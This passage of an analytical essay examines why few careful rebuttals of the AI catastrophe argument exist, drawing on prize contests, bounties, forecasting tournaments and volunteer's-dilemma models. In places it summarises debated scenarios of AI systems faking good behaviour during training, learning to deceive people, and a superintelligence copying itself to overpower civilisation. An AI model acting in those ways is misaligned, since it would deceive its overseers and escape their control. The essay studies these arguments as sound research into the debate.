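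The largest offer came in September 2022 from the Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund estimated a 15% chance of a catastrophe through loss of control if somebody built artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. AGI here means, roughly, AI that can do any human job cheaply. The fund offered $500,000 for a new analysis that moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It offered similar prizes for changing its estimates of when AGI would arrive. A critic could also win $200,000 for the best standard critique of the fund's position, even if it didn't move any estimate far enough. Garfinkel's criticism was one of three earlier works that the fund thought might have qualified.

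Nick Beckstead, who announced the prize, noted that some people think speculation about AI is silly and that experts could easily explain its errors but "can't be bothered" to engage with it. He hoped the prizes would show whether they were right.

The fund would pay for movement in either direction, so the offer did not appeal only to critics. If Beckstead had expected the entries to lower his estimate on average, he should have lowered it already. Suppose he had been certain that an entry would move him from 15% to either 7% or 35%, the two thresholds. The chance of moving to 7% would have to be about 71%, because 0.71 × 7 + 0.29 × 35 is about 15. So he should have expected more than a quarter of such entries to raise his estimate.

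The fund judged the entries itself, and it acknowledged that critics might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI safety would admit a mistake. It therefore arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, to review some of the entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly denied an entry one of the largest prizes, its author could still get $200,000. The fund did not promise to read every entry. It planned to rely partly on other researchers to recommend entries, and some readers feared that these researchers would be people who already agreed with the fund. One reader pointed out that in another recent contest, half the winning entries had received almost no votes or comments on the forum.

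Beckstead invited readers to predict why the prize might fail. One reader thought three months was too short. That deadline would suit people who already had a counterargument in mind or in an unfinished draft, but not those who still had to work one out.

Another reader thought experts would want to know why earlier criticism had changed so little. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had published outside reviews of the reports Beckstead relied on. One report considered whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year. Of the three academic economists who reviewed it, one thought such growth very unlikely and another put the chance at around zero, but Beckstead cited the report anyway. Its author replied that he had answered the reviewers and that they had also praised the work. Whoever was right, an expert who saw this exchange could reasonably wonder whether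 months of her own work would achieve more.

Nobody found out, because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, before the deadline, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Later that month, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced a replacement. In *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, its employee Jason Schukraft (2022) explained that he did not want the work people had already done to go to waste.

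*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) set out the rules in March 2023, with six prizes worth $225,000 in total. Each essay had to address either the chance that AGI would arrive by 2043 or the chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. A panel of Open Philanthropy employees would judge the essays, giving two thirds of the weight to how far an essay changed their beliefs and one third to how well it clarified the underlying concepts. The judges' own estimates of the chance of such a catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

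The contest attracted 135 entries, according to Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. These were the winners:

| Prize | Author | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect advanced AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution gives no evidence that AI will suddenly outgrow its safety training |
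| $37,500 | David Wheaton | Training has less than a 1% chance of producing, by default, a system that fakes good behaviour |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | We can get a starting estimate of the risk from how often comparable events have happened |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | Systems that learn by imitating people would probably not cause a catastrophe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Uncertainty about each step of the argument makes a low-risk future more likely than a single estimate suggests |

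Pope's essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, is the closest of the six to a careful rebuttal. The "sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's name for a moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas, but whatever made it behave well does not extend to them. Defenders of the idea point to human history. Our ancestors hunted and gathered for hundreds of thousands of years, then built cities and spacecraft within a few thousand, with much the same brains.

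Pope argues that this leap had a cause that doesn't apply to AI. People learn far faster than their genes evolve, but for most of human history nearly everything a person learned was lost when that person died. Once people could pass on a lot of knowledge through culture, it accumulated and human abilities rose sharply. AI developers have never faced that loss, because each new system already learns from an enormous store of human writing. So AI has no similar gain to make from preserving knowledge that was previously lost.

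He also disputes the lesson that defenders draw from people's love of ice cream, that a system can behave well in training and go wrong in a new environment. People who love ice cream today learned to like it by eating it, rather than growing up on the savannah and then changing. Pope compares this to training a new system with different rewards, and thinks developers can avoid the result by not rewarding behaviour they do not want. He accepts that AI could still progress very quickly, for example by doing AI research, but does not think such rapid progress would make safety training fail in the way Soares fears.

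If Pope is right, defenders of a sudden jump lose one of their favourite pieces of evidence. They could still argue for the jump in other ways, and most of the five premises would be unaffected. Barnett and colleagues criticised the comparison with evolution on similar grounds two years later, without a prize.

When a reader asked how Open Philanthropy's views had changed, Schukraft answered that he would not interpret the winning entries as having moved the judges "a ton". The judges had also rewarded some essays for arguing clearly for conclusions the judges rejected. Schukraft was not surprised that the winners were more sceptical than Open Philanthropy, because the judges had been looking for the best challenges to its views. The winners' scepticism is therefore poor evidence that the sceptical entries were better than the alarmed ones.

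We would expect judges to remain unmoved if critics have no answer, but also if the judges were stubborn or if each essay answered only one of their several reasons for worry. As soon as the rules appeared, Thorstad had suggested that most of the panel should be outside experts, as is normal for a scientific prize, because a group of like-minded people is bad at recognising its own mistakes. Schukraft shared the concern about groupthink, and expected most entries to come from people with the same basic outlook as the staff. But he wanted the essays to inform Open Philanthropy's thinking, and he thought outsiders would find it harder to represent its views.

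Both had a point, because they wanted different things from the contest. A funder deciding whether to change its grants needs to know what persuades its own staff. But Thorstad's panel would have been a much better test of whether good rebuttals exist, since an essay can find a real flaw without persuading someone who has spent years on the other side.

### What a prize is worth to a critic

The expected pay for entering was low. Six of the 135 entries (4.4%) won, and the prizes averaged $1,667 across all entries. Someone who spent 300 hours on a careful rebuttal and had an average chance of winning could expect $5.56 an hour.

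The researcher who needs $56,000 would not have entered even if certain of a first prize. If she valued her time at only $50 an hour, she would need $14,000. With an average prize of $37,500, she would have to believe she had a 37% chance of winning, more than eight times the average entrant's chance. Such a contest appeals more to people who already know the subject well enough to write an entry quickly, and most of them come from in or around the AI safety movement.

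A writer called porby, who had a part-time grant for AI safety, said in the comments under the pre-announcement that it was "extremely unlikely" that his entry for the Future Fund's prize would exist without a financial incentive. He took the time for it from a week of work unrelated to AI. However, his essay argued that powerful AI was coming soon, so in this case the money led to another argument for concern. In November 2022 Halperin, who later shared a first prize, joined another reader in asking whether recent work would be eligible.

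Other commenters doubted that contests produce much good work that people would not have done anyway. Contests can also discourage people from sharing their work. porby noticed that a different prize gave him a reason to withhold information so that his entry would seem more original, though he published the information anyway. Another reader objected that the Future Fund's rule of accepting only unpublished work discouraged part-time researchers from showing people a draft and improving it over several months. Showing a draft to defenders of the argument is the easiest way to learn how they will reply.

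Open Philanthropy published the contest rules 12 weeks before the deadline. The contest also accepted anything published since the Future Fund's announcement, so people who had followed the subject from the start had about eight months. Thorstad recommended at least six months for original research. The judges warned that they would find it harder to engage with essays of more than 5,000 words, which leaves about 1,000 words for each of the five premises.

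A salary or grant avoids most of these difficulties because it pays critics for their time whether or not they persuade anyone. Donors who worry about AI partly funded Thorstad's positions and grants, and he used the time to write a rebuttal that passed peer review. This is only one case, but it suggests that paying people to study the argument works better than paying them only if they persuade someone.

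### Small bounties

A member of the Effective Altruism Forum offered much smaller payments, between $20 and $100, to AI ethicists who would explain publicly why preventing AI from killing everyone is not a real and important issue. He had in mind the researchers around Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, and those who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Melanie Mitchell would each get $100. Their arguments had to be about AI itself, not the culture or motives of the people who fear it. The arguments did not have to persuade him, and a link to something already published would be enough.

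The offer drew one recorded response. Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, recommended their own book. But a commenter pointed out that Torres thinks AI could cause extinction and objects to the movement that has formed around the danger.

At $200 an hour, $100 pays for half an hour, which is too little time to write a careful rebuttal but plenty to send a link to one. The others' silence is therefore weak evidence that they had no careful rebuttal ready to send. But they may never have seen the offer, or may not have wanted to defend their views to a stranger for a small payment.

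The AI Futures Project invited criticism of its AI 2027 scenario from the beginning. Its *About Us* page offers $100 to anyone who finds an error, at least $250 to anyone who changes the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

Two critics of the AI 2027 forecasts earned $500 each. They were titotal, for *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), and Peter Johnson, who complained that the forecast assumed such explosive growth that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports the effect of addressing the problems the two had found, along with a few that the project had found itself. In one version of the model, the median date for an AI that can program better than a company's best engineers moved from August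 2027 to November 2029. The chance of its arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

These critics had far more effect on the people they criticised than the winners of Open Philanthropy's contest did. They were criticising a calculation, so both sides could rerun it and see that some of the criticisms were correct. But they were disputing a forecast rather than one of the five premises.

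The $500 was probably not why titotal wrote the critique. If the critique took 50 hours, the payment comes to $10 an hour, and titotal had written many similar articles without pay.

The $2,500 on offer also produced few good alternatives, although nearly a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, one of the scenario's authors said he was disappointed by how little high-quality work had built on it. Some people had written thoughtful responses, but the alternative scenarios were less exciting than the authors had hoped. The prize may have been too small, because a detailed scenario takes much longer to write than a list of errors.

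The group also offered bets, which reward a critic for being right without requiring an essay. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* describes two. Diego Basch bet $100 that no AI would reach the superhuman programming milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit accepted odds of eight to one against the new scenario proving as accurate as an earlier one by the same lead author. But most of the proposed bets depended on whether AI would improve explosively in 2027 or 2028, and the group could take that bet only a limited number of times. A bet also doesn't explain why a sceptic is confident.

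### Sceptics who only had to talk

Other projects spared sceptics the work of writing a full rebuttal. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists to estimate various dangers to humanity and try to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median specialist put it at 3%. Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its view of AI, which placed them ahead of all 135 essays in its contest, and gave the institute a separate award of $75,000.

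The superforecasters hardly changed their estimates during the tournament. Some people thought they had not spent enough time on AI or had not met the right experts, and the institute's next project addressed both complaints. It brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The worried participants were all specialists, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. These were their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

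| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

These sceptics spent many hours on the arguments and were not convinced, so studying the case in detail does not persuade everyone. However, the institute chose them because they were sceptical, so we can't conclude that most people would react as they did.

A superforecaster who had taken part in the earlier tournament drew a stronger conclusion in an online discussion of the results. He argued that if a long chain of reasoning fails to persuade careful people who have no stake in it, the reasoning is probably not good enough to overcome the usual presumption against complicated predictions. Someone replied that the superforecasters had earned their reputations on political questions that were settled within months, and that several of the worried participants had records at least as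 good. The superforecaster accepted that the superforecasters might be wrong about the exact risk, but thought their failure to be persuaded still counted against the argument.

The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. When asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median estimate of 30% and the worried participants 40%. Many of these sceptics apparently doubted that AI would cause a disaster this century more than they doubted that it could cause one at all. Someone who thinks this has little reason to write a refutation of all five premises, because she may partly accept them.

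For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 people within effective altruism who thought the danger from AI was small or received too much attention. He found them by advertising in the movement's online groups. He did not try to change their minds, and raised counterarguments only when this helped him understand their views. He wrote up their reasons himself, so they only had to talk to him.

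The paid critics raised many objections. One disputed premise 1, arguing that current methods lack some unknown ingredient of intelligence, so progress with them does not show that we are getting closer to intelligence. Another thought that a machine could not learn to deceive people, because it would need millions of attempts and nobody can simulate human minds for it to practise on. A third disputed premise 5, saying that humans owe their power to cooperation among millions of people rather than to individual cleverness, so a single superintelligence would face an entire civilisation.

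Each of these objections identifies a step that might fail, but none is yet a careful rebuttal. Defenders would reply, for example, that a system can learn about deception from the large amount of human writing that describes or practises it, and that a superintelligence could make millions of cooperating copies of itself. Some objections are also outdated. One interviewee thought a computer would never come up with its own reasonable answer to a complicated question, such as when AGI might arrive, but chatbots now routinely answer such questions.

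Trötzmüller had studied AI safety for about 150 hours and believed the risk was substantial. He found a few of the sceptics' arguments convincing but did not meaningfully change his mind. He thought some of the sceptics reasoned well, while others relied on points already refuted in texts they had never come across. 60% of his interviewees had spent 50 hours or less reading, thinking or talking about the subject. The interviews suggest that doubters readily offer objections when they don't have to write them up, but that many have not read enough to turn an objection into a careful rebuttal.

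### Prizes for the other side

People who worry about AI have also paid for arguments in favour of their own view. The *AI Safety Arguments Competition* offered $20,000 for paragraphs and single sentences that would help convince policymakers, technology executives or machine-learning researchers that the risk is real and important. The organisers planned to choose between 20 and 40 winners, so the average prize would be $500 to $1,000. Someone could therefore earn as much for one winning sentence as titotal did for a long critique of AI 2027.

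*$20k in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials* announced the results and offered another $20,000 for explanations of AI safety for the public. Later the Future of Life Institute gave $70,000 to the winners of a contest for creative work about the dangers of superintelligence, including $20,000 for the short film *Writing Doom*.

Some LessWrong readers disliked the first of these contests because it rewarded arguments for being persuasive, not for being true. The site's moderators took the announcement off the front page, which they reserve for posts that explain rather than persuade. One moderator suggested paying for the best arguments on both sides, and thought sceptics might find that more convincing.

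These three efforts offered a total of $110,000. Open Philanthropy and the AI Futures Project paid about $301,000 for challenges to their own views, if we include the award for the forecasting tournament. So a lack of prize money does not explain why there are fewer texts against the argument than for it. But the prizes are tiny compared with the salaries of people who work on AI safety full-time. All of this money came from believers, and none from doubters who wanted the AI risk argument refuted, as we would expect if most doubters do not care very much.

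### Cheaper drafts

A prize gives critics more to gain from writing, and AI tools reduce the work. In 2022, readers of the *AI Safety Arguments Competition* were already using GPT-3, an early language model, to generate one-line arguments. Open Philanthropy's contest allowed AI-generated text only as a labelled example, so its 135 entries don't show what critics can do with these tools.

Drafting is only part of the work of a rebuttal. Suppose that a rebuttal takes 300 hours: 200 for reading, 60 for drafting and 40 for answering replies. If an AI tool does nine tenths of the drafting, the total falls only to 246 hours. In Diekmann's game, if there are very many experts and each would gain the equivalent of about 333 hours from a rebuttal, the chance that nobody writes one drops from just under 90% to about 74%. If the tool also halves the reading, the total is 146 hours and the chance is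 about 44%. A researcher willing to spend at most 20 hours on the subject would not write the rebuttal in either case.

An AI tool might save more time if it could also find the flaws in an argument. *Appendix B — Grant Proposal* describes a project to compare AI evaluations of research with human ones, and gives early results from 55 papers. The model, GPT-5.2 Pro, found some of the problems that human experts had identified and missed others. It seemed better at finding problems of method than errors that require knowledge of a particular field. It also raised many additional objections that somebody would have to check.

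A critic who asked such a tool to examine premise 4 might get twenty objections in a few minutes but need weeks to find out which ones defenders had already answered. If she published all twenty without checking, her readers would have to do that work. The tools have made it much easier to produce text that looks like a careful rebuttal, but we do not know whether they have led to more rebuttals that are careful. To find out, somebody would have to read each new article and judge its quality, not just count them.

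## How much of the silence each explanation can account for

Whether someone writes a rebuttal depends on academic credit, fees, concern about the AI risk argument and the hope that a colleague will do the work. The effect of each factor depends on the others, so we cannot assign free-riding and weak credit separate shares of the silence and expect the shares to add up to 100%.

### One expert's decision

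Suppose an expert knows which step of the argument fails. She values the existence of a careful rebuttal at 2, whoever writes it, and writing one would take time and effort worth 10 to her. If she writes it, she also earns academic credit that nobody else shares. The table shows how much she gains by writing rather than not writing, for three amounts of credit.

| Credit for writing | Gain if nobody else will write | Gain if somebody else will | What she does |
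|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 1 − 10 = −7 | 1 − 10 = −9 | Never writes |
| 9 | 2 + 9 − 10 = +1 | 9 − 10 = −1 | Writes only if nobody else will |
| 11 | 2 + 11 − 10 = +3 | 11 − 10 = +1 | Writes at once |

Bergstrom and colleagues would call her a no-not-me type in the first row, a last-resort type in the second and a let-me-do-it type in the third. Free-riding matters only in the second row. An editor's assurance that no colleague was working on a rebuttal would change her mind if her credit was 9, but not if it was 1 or 11.

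She free-rides whenever her credit is between 8 and 10. That range is 2 wide because she values the rebuttal at 2. If she valued it at 0.5, she would free-ride only when her credit was between 9.5 and 10. So if doubters care very little whether anyone refutes the argument, as titotal believes, few of them can be free-riding.

Inside that range, a small change in credit has a large effect. Her net cost is 10 minus her credit, and in Diekmann's game the chance that nobody in a very large field writes is just under the net cost divided by the benefit. That chance is 10% with credit of 9.8, 50% with 9 and 90% with 8.2. The typical citation penalty for replications in economics, between zero and 22%, may therefore matter more than it seems. A 22% loss would reduce credit of 11 to 8.6, and she would go from writing whatever others did to free-riding. It would reduce credit of 9 to 7, and she would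 then refuse even if she were the only person who could write.

The other two explanations affect the same decision. Suppose her credit would be 11, but she is not sure that she can find the flaw, and a failed attempt would earn nothing. She will then write only if she is at least 77% confident of success when nobody else is writing, and she needs to be 91% confident to write whatever her colleagues do. An argument that is merely difficult to refute can therefore keep someone with good reasons to write from doing so. Existing rebuttals can have the same effect. If scattered articles already provide 1.5 of the 2 that she hopes for, a new text adds only 0.5, and credit of 9 is no longer enough.

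### Shares that add up to more than 100%

The expert whose credit is 1 would write if her credit rose to 11, so weak credit accounts for all of her silence. But if her credit stayed at 1 and she valued the rebuttal at 12 instead of 2, she would write if nobody else did. By that test, her lack of motivation also accounts for all of her silence.

Epidemiologists often meet this problem. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate it with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Each year there are 12 cases per 100,000 among people who smoke and drink, 3 among those who only drink, and 4 among those who only smoke. If the people who do both had never smoked, 9 of their 12 cases would not have occurred, so smoking accounts for 75%. If they had never drunk, 8 would not have occurred, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The total is 142% because cases that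 need both causes are counted under each.

Rothman and Greenland also describe a dispute from the 1970s about an unpublished paper that attributed as much as 40% of cancer to people's jobs. Some critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet and alcohol, and objected that much less than 40% was left. The objection fails because smoking and asbestos at work can both contribute to the same cancer. Likewise, even if a lack of motivation accounts for 90% of the experts who stay silent, weak credit could account for more than 10%.

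The share we measure for each explanation also depends on whom we compare. Rothman and Greenland give the example of fowl that develop yellow legs only if they belong to a certain strain and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will attribute the yellow legs to genes, while a farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain and varies the corn will attribute them to diet. Similarly, differences in concern might seem to explain who writes rebuttals if we compared philosophers with similar jobs, while credit might seem to explain it if we compared equally concerned people in different jobs.

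The Clickworker experiments give an estimate, for small tasks, of how many refusals would disappear if people could not leave the work to others. *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2020) first reported the larger experiment, in which 46% of workers refused the extra ratings when a teammate could earn the bonus for them. When each worker's bonus depended only on that worker, 32% refused. Free-riding therefore accounts for about a third of the refusals in the teams. The comparison group had only 196 people, so the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half.

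Bergstrom and colleagues' experiment gives almost the same fraction. When helping cost $1, about 20% of people refused if there were up to three potential helpers, and about 30% refused if there were more. When it cost $4, about 40% refused if they were the only potential helper, and about 60% refused if there were three or more. In both cases, about a third of the refusals with more potential helpers would not have occurred with fewer.

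This does not mean the other explanations account for the remaining two thirds. On Clickworker, 73% refused when there was no bonus, and a personal bonus eliminated more than half of those refusals. Motivation is also hard to separate from effort. Hillenbrand and colleagues found that workers with a high "subjective cost" were less likely to volunteer, but this measure was based partly on how tiring the task was and partly on how little the worker cared about data quality. How long a worker had taken on the first set of ratings made no detectable difference to whether they volunteered.

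The refusals are by individuals, and most of the groups still got a volunteer, so the result doesn't mean that free-riding causes a third of the scarcity of rebuttals either. A rebuttal also takes months instead of minutes, so many more people would presumably refuse even if they were the only ones who could write it.

### What silence shows about the argument

How far silence counts in the argument's favour depends on how often a refutable argument would go unanswered, and the explanations imply very different answers. Suppose we start from even odds that somebody could refute the argument, and assume that silence is certain if nobody can. Let *s* be the probability that a refutable argument goes unanswered. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the argument is irrefutable, once we learn that nobody has answered it, is

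0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5*s*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *s*).

| What experts do if the argument is refutable | Chance of silence | Chance that the argument is irrefutable, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| They wait for one another, and the effort is small compared with the benefit | 0.1 | 91% |
| They wait for one another, and the effort is nearly as large as the benefit | 0.9 | 53% |
| None of them would write in any case | 1 | 50% |
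| One in 100 of 100 aware experts would write regardless | At most 0.37 | At least 73% |

All of these inputs, including the even odds, are illustrative. A reader who initially gave the argument a 10% chance of being irrefutable would end at 53% in the first row and 11% in the second.

The last row includes let-me-do-it types. They made up 15 to 36% of Bergstrom and colleagues' subjects, but paying a few dollars is much easier than writing a rebuttal, so the row uses an assumed share of only 1%. Experts who have never encountered the argument cannot volunteer to refute it, and most of Field's respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, so the row also uses an assumed total of only 100 experts who are aware of the argument, regardless of the field's size. The chance that none of the 100 is a let-me-do-it type is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The chance of silence may be lower, because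 other experts might write too.

Eager volunteers also give everyone else a reason to wait. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 is eager. If the effort of writing offsets nine tenths of what a last-resort type would gain, she abstains once she is more than 10% sure that somebody else will write. All the last-resort types therefore abstain, and the chance of silence is 37%, compared with 90% if there were no eager volunteers. If the effort offsets only a tenth of the gain, she abstains only once she is more than 90% sure. In equilibrium, just enough last-resort types then write to keep the chance of silence at about 10%, the same as without eager volunteers. This assumes that last-resort types know how common eager volunteers are.

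The 73% is sensitive to guesses that nobody has checked:

- If only one aware expert in 1,000 would write regardless, the chance that all 100 stay silent can be as high as 90%, and silence may raise the probability of irrefutability only to 53%.
- Some aware experts accept the argument and would not try to refute it. If half of them do, only 50 potential critics remain, and the figure is 62%.
- Experts may not decide independently. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the subject's bad reputation keeps all of them away at once. The chance of silence then rises to 68%, and the figure falls to 59%.

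### Irrefutable does not mean true

An argument can also be impossible to refute because it is too vague, and Barnett and colleagues say this of the case made by Yudkowsky and Soares. If they are right, the lack of refutations is not evidence for the argument.

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, analyse a similar inference in science. Physicists sometimes trust a theory partly because nobody has found an alternative, even when they cannot test it directly. Dawid and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, the failure to find an alternative raises the probability that the theory agrees with all past and future observations. The failure suggests that few alternatives exist, in which case scientists are more likely to have found the right theory already.

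But scientists may also have failed to find an alternative to a theory because the problem is too hard for them. Dawid and colleagues show that the failure supports this possibility too, possibly more strongly than it supports the theory. They consider scientists who have searched hard for a long time, but few people have searched for flaws in the AI risk argument that way.

Suppose that an AI risk argument is equally likely to be sound, too vague to refute, refutable but too hard for anyone to have refuted so far, or easy to refute. Assume that experts would leave an easy refutation unwritten a tenth of the time, and that silence is certain in the other three cases. If nobody has refuted the argument, the first three possibilities each have a probability of 32%, and the last has 3%. Even though experts rarely free-ride in this example, their silence raises the probability that the argument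 is sound only from 25% to 32%.

In a post on the Oxford University Press blog, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger warn that the increase in a theory's probability may be substantial or tiny. They suggest in their paper that scientists could estimate it from how often similar theories have later passed tests. They admit that philosophical theories have no such record. The AI risk argument has much the same difficulty, since it is about systems far more capable than any built so far.

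### What each explanation predicts

Because silence alone cannot separate the explanations, we have to compare what each one predicts about other things.

| Explanation | Larger group | Payment | Public recognition | Companies with money at stake | Who writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts wait for one another | Each person is less likely to write, and silence becomes slightly more likely | A modest fee is enough | Helps | Pay for a rebuttal if nobody else will write it | Whoever can do it most easily |
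| Doubters have little reason to write | Silence becomes less likely | Must cover nearly all the work | Helps only those who want attention | Have a reason to write that others lack | People with an unusual reason to care |
| Academic careers do not reward rebuttals | Silence becomes less likely | Can replace the missing credit | Helps if employers count it | Can employ critics who do not need credit | People with secure jobs or outside universities |
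| Critics have no answer | No correct rebuttal appears | Brings in rebuttals that fail | Brings in rebuttals that fail | Avoid the argument or pay for bad rebuttals | People who make mistakes or stay worried |
| The rebuttals already exist | More of them exist | Brings in links and reprints | Helps readers find them | Can promote existing texts | People whom believers seldom read |
| **Observed** | Individuals often volunteer less, but large groups usually succeed | Many entries, but judges hardly moved | Helps when the task is easy, and perhaps slightly when it is hard | Mostly advertisements, with one rebuttal by a company's founders | Mostly people in or near effective altruism |

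The evidence on group size counts against Diekmann's equilibrium, but it may not apply to rebuttals. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) explains the success of its large groups by adding random influences to each person's choice. If each of 100 people has a 3% chance of volunteering on impulse, somebody will do so 95% of the time. People may give up a small sum on impulse, but nobody spends 300 hours on a rebuttal that way. Kopányi-Peuker's finding that a higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups is also hard to reconcile with the equilibrium, but her costs were only a few euros.

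Experts have only a vague idea of how many colleagues could write a rebuttal. Hillenbrand and colleagues tested the effect of such uncertainty by telling some workers that their team had, for example, between 20 and 40 members instead of exactly 30. When the size was uncertain, 53% volunteered, compared with 54% when it was exact. Theory predicts that uncertainty should make people more willing to volunteer, because the team might be small.

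Offering payment should help show whether critics lack a reward or lack an answer. Open Philanthropy's contest did not show this clearly, because the judges could have missed a good answer. Schukraft could easily imagine another panel reasonably choosing different winners. In an exchange with Thorstad below the announcement he wrote with Favaloro, he also acknowledged that the judges might fail to recognise an excellent point from someone with a very different worldview.

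Free-riding and weak credit both predict that recognition will help, so evidence that it does would not show which explanation is right. Recognition may also have little effect on demanding work. When helping cost $4, the increase in let-me-do-it types that Bergstrom and colleagues found was well within the margin of error.

Companies with money at stake are a poor test because they wanted votes and favourable laws more than a refutation. The main exception, the reply by Barnett and colleagues, fits Olson's idea that a member with enough to gain will supply a public good alone, but one case is not enough to tell how often this happens.

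The critics are mostly people in or near effective altruism, who have an unusual reason to care about the argument, and this fits the motivation gap. A commenter on *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* thought the best criticism from within AI alignment came from people who roughly accept the case in *Superintelligence* but dispute many details. These people are still worried, which also fits the view that critics have no answer. But Thorstad and titotal know the arguments well and are much less worried, so knowing the arguments does not always lead critics to accept the conclusion.

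The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's survey gives mixed evidence on motivation. Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers analysed named existential risk as the greatest worry about AI, and another 4% named alignment and control. Most of the researchers surveyed therefore have other priorities, as the motivation gap predicts. But 5.1%, about 190 people, were most worried about hype, meaning exaggerated claims about AI. One of them complained that people see AI as an evil in itself, as if in a science fiction film. Others probably had inflated promises in mind rather than warnings of extinction. The survey did not cover whether any of them had read the AI risk argument or would be willing to spend months answering it.
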